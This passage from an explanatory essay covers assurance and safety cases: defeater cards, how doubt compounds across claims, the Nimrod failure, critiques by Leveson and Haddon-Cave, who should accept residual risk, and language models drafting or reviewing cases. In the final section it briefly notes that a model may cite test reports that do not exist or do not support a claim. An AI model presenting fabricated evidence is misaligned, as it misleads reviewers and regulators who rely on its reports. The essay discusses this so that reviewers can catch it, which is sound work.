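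One of their examples is a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that combining sensors makes detection more reliable, but the sensors disagreed in glare or partial cloud, and the drone took evasive action too late in two of eight test flights. The team responded by stopping the camera from pointing near the sun, which deals with glare but not with cloud or cluttered radar signals. The one-page card lists the failure of several sensors at once as a remaining risk, so a reviewer can see that the remedy covers only part of the problem.

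In the paper, the people who designed the cards evaluate them only through two case studies. They leave user studies to future work, so it isn't known whether the cards help reviewers find more faults. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records minor doubts and leaves out serious ones to make its case look strong. For an ethical argument, the card also needs a field for the people who would be harmed, because its "who" refers only to those who examined the defeater.

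### How doubt accumulates

A case can be weak even if every claim in it looks strong. Suppose the top claim needs five others to be true, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. Imagine 100 equally plausible versions of the world, with each claim false in five of them. If no two claims are ever false in the same version, then at least one is false in 25 of the 100. The reviewer can therefore be sure of only:

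1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75, or 75%

If five claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is at least 75%, however the claims are related. If the claims are independent, some of the failures overlap and the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which is only two percentage points higher. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 95%.

To reach 95% overall, the company would need about 99% for each of the five claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for part of a case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyber attacks. That part had seven components, and each needed 99.3%. They expect that level to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. A full safety case has many more than seven components.

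Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both calculations, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either for general use. The calculations ignore why a claim is in the argument, so deleting a necessary claim raises the total. The newer method uses a different formula for each kind of step. If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, it multiplies their doubts, so doubts of 5% and 10% leave 0.5%, unless one attack can defeat both.

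Another of the new formulas, for claims that cover separate situations, needs care in an ethical argument. Bloomfield and Rushby take an average weighted by each situation's share of the concern. The table applies this formula to a claim that the detector stays within its limit on misses. The figures are illustrative, and each group is weighted by its share of encounters.

| Group | Share of encounters | Confidence that the detector is within the limit |
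|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 90% | 97% |
| Children | 9% | 95% |
| Wheelchair users | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is 96%, which may be a fair figure for a claim about encounters in general. But if the company claims that the detector is within the limit for *every* group, confidence can't be higher than 50%, and the guaranteed minimum is 1 − (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.50), or 42%. A reviewer who sees a single high figure for a fairness claim should ask how the company combined the groups.

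Other research gives more general reasons to distrust such figures. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in assurance cases and got implausible results from all of them by slightly altering the inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these problems, though so far that is their own assessment. Barrett and colleagues found that credible numbers were difficult to produce but that trying to produce them improved the case. The safest use of the numbers is to find the weakest branch of an argument, not to claim that a taxi is 96% safe.

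### The case against safety cases

The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, the British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and its customer didn't realise how much was unfinished. The independent adviser supported the result without checking it properly. Reading the case in the order above would have exposed the problem early, because it couldn't show that all hazards were under control when most of them had no conclusion.

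Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the method encourages such failures. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Critics also complain that nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge the criticism and write that industries adopt safety cases for their "face validity", meaning they look sensible. Better evidence would be hard to get. If an industry has a major accident every ten years on average, there is a 37% chance (*e*⁻¹) that it will have none in the next ten years even if nothing changes. Safety cases also tend to be introduced alongside new regulators and rules, as they were after Piper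 Alpha, so it is hard to tell which reform helped.

#### The replies

Assurance 2.0 is partly a reply to the charge of bias, because it requires developers to look for defeaters, or reasons why they might be wrong. This helps only if the search is thorough. Developers who choose the defeaters can choose ones that are easy to rebut, so Barrett and colleagues want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the case.

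Feakins and colleagues answer a newer set of critics, who object to safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some critics say developers should collect evidence instead of writing arguments. Others read the British military standard as allowing testing to stop once there is one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny. A proper safety case includes evidence gathered throughout the system's life, and the military's guidance requires safety management for just as long. They think some AI researchers have invited the criticism by making a safety case only at release and basing it on tests that found nothing dangerous.

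This is a good account of what a safety case should be, and it would rule out the one for the Nimrod. It doesn't answer Leveson's objection, though, because a team can spend 20 years looking only for reassuring evidence. The account could also become circular, because if supporters dismiss every failed safety case as improper, no failure can count against the method.

Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would draw attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Researchers could settle part of the dispute with an experiment. They could plant the same faults in two sets of documents about one system, add an assurance case to only one set, and count how many faults reviewers find in each. This would show whether assurance cases help reviewers find more faults, but not whether they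 save lives.

### Who should decide what is acceptable?

An assessor may be 97% confident that the taxis miss fewer than 1% of wheelchair users during an attack. Whether 1% is acceptable is a separate question, on which an engineer has no special authority.

Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. They say the "risk owner", the organisation responsible for the system, usually decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. For the taxis, the risk owner is the company that collects the fares. It should make the first proposal, but it has too much at stake to make the final decision.

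A regulator has the public authority to stop a service, but it depends on what the company tells it, as the Cruise crash showed. Lee and colleagues propose that developers build the assurance case, government bodies or accredited outsiders validate it, and a registry keep every version for later oversight. The validators would check whether the case is complete and consistent, meets the relevant standards and has authentic evidence. An unfair system might pass these checks if it were thoroughly documented.

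Affected groups know best what a risk or a lost service would mean for them, and the social-contract test in PRAISE depends on their objections. But the company may choose which representatives to invite, and a small group, such as wheelchair users, will lose any vote. Recording each objection and the answer to it protects such a group better than a vote does.

Courts usually become involved after somebody has been hurt. They hear one dispute at a time and may take years, but they can make a company disclose documents and make its witnesses answer questions under oath. Their rulings also shape the general standard. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed, England's Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, a test that British regulators still apply.

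The most defensible arrangement gives each party the role it is equipped for. Assessors judge the evidence and inferences, and affected groups state their objections. The regulator makes the decision and publishes an answer to every objection, and a court can overturn the decision if the regulator ignored one. A reviewer can quickly check for this by looking at who signed the statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. In a weak case, either nobody has signed it or only the company has.

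### Cases drafted by language models

Language models can produce text that looks like an assurance case, so reviewers should expect model-written drafts. Research has mostly tested models on smaller parts of the work. *CoDefeater* (2024), an earlier paper by four of the researchers behind defeater cards, used two case studies to examine whether language models could help analysts find defeaters. The study of GPT-4 Turbo dealt with the same task, and both studies used models that are now well out of date.

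To estimate probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They replaced the experts with language models, which they argue makes the process easier to reproduce than a human panel and potentially more transparent. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may produce similar estimates because they share a mistake.

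Bloomfield and Rushby took part in experiments in which models such as ChatGPT translated claims from ordinary language into a structured form that logic software can check. They still rely on people to judge whether each step of the argument is sound. None of these studies measures whether a language model can draft a complete case that passes expert review.

For now, a reviewer should treat a machine-drafted case as unchecked. Fluent prose makes a missing step harder to notice, and a model may cite a test report that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, so the reviewer has to open every item of evidence. If the same model wrote the argument and the list of defeaters, both may have the same gaps. Gohar and colleagues want each card to name any automated tool used to produce it, which would let a reviewer see when one model wrote both.

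A company that uses a model as a reviewer can test it by planting known faults in an old case. If the model finds 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on such faults is about 51% to 91%. Some of the planted faults have to be omissions, such as a group that nobody listed, because these leave no faulty sentence for the model to find.
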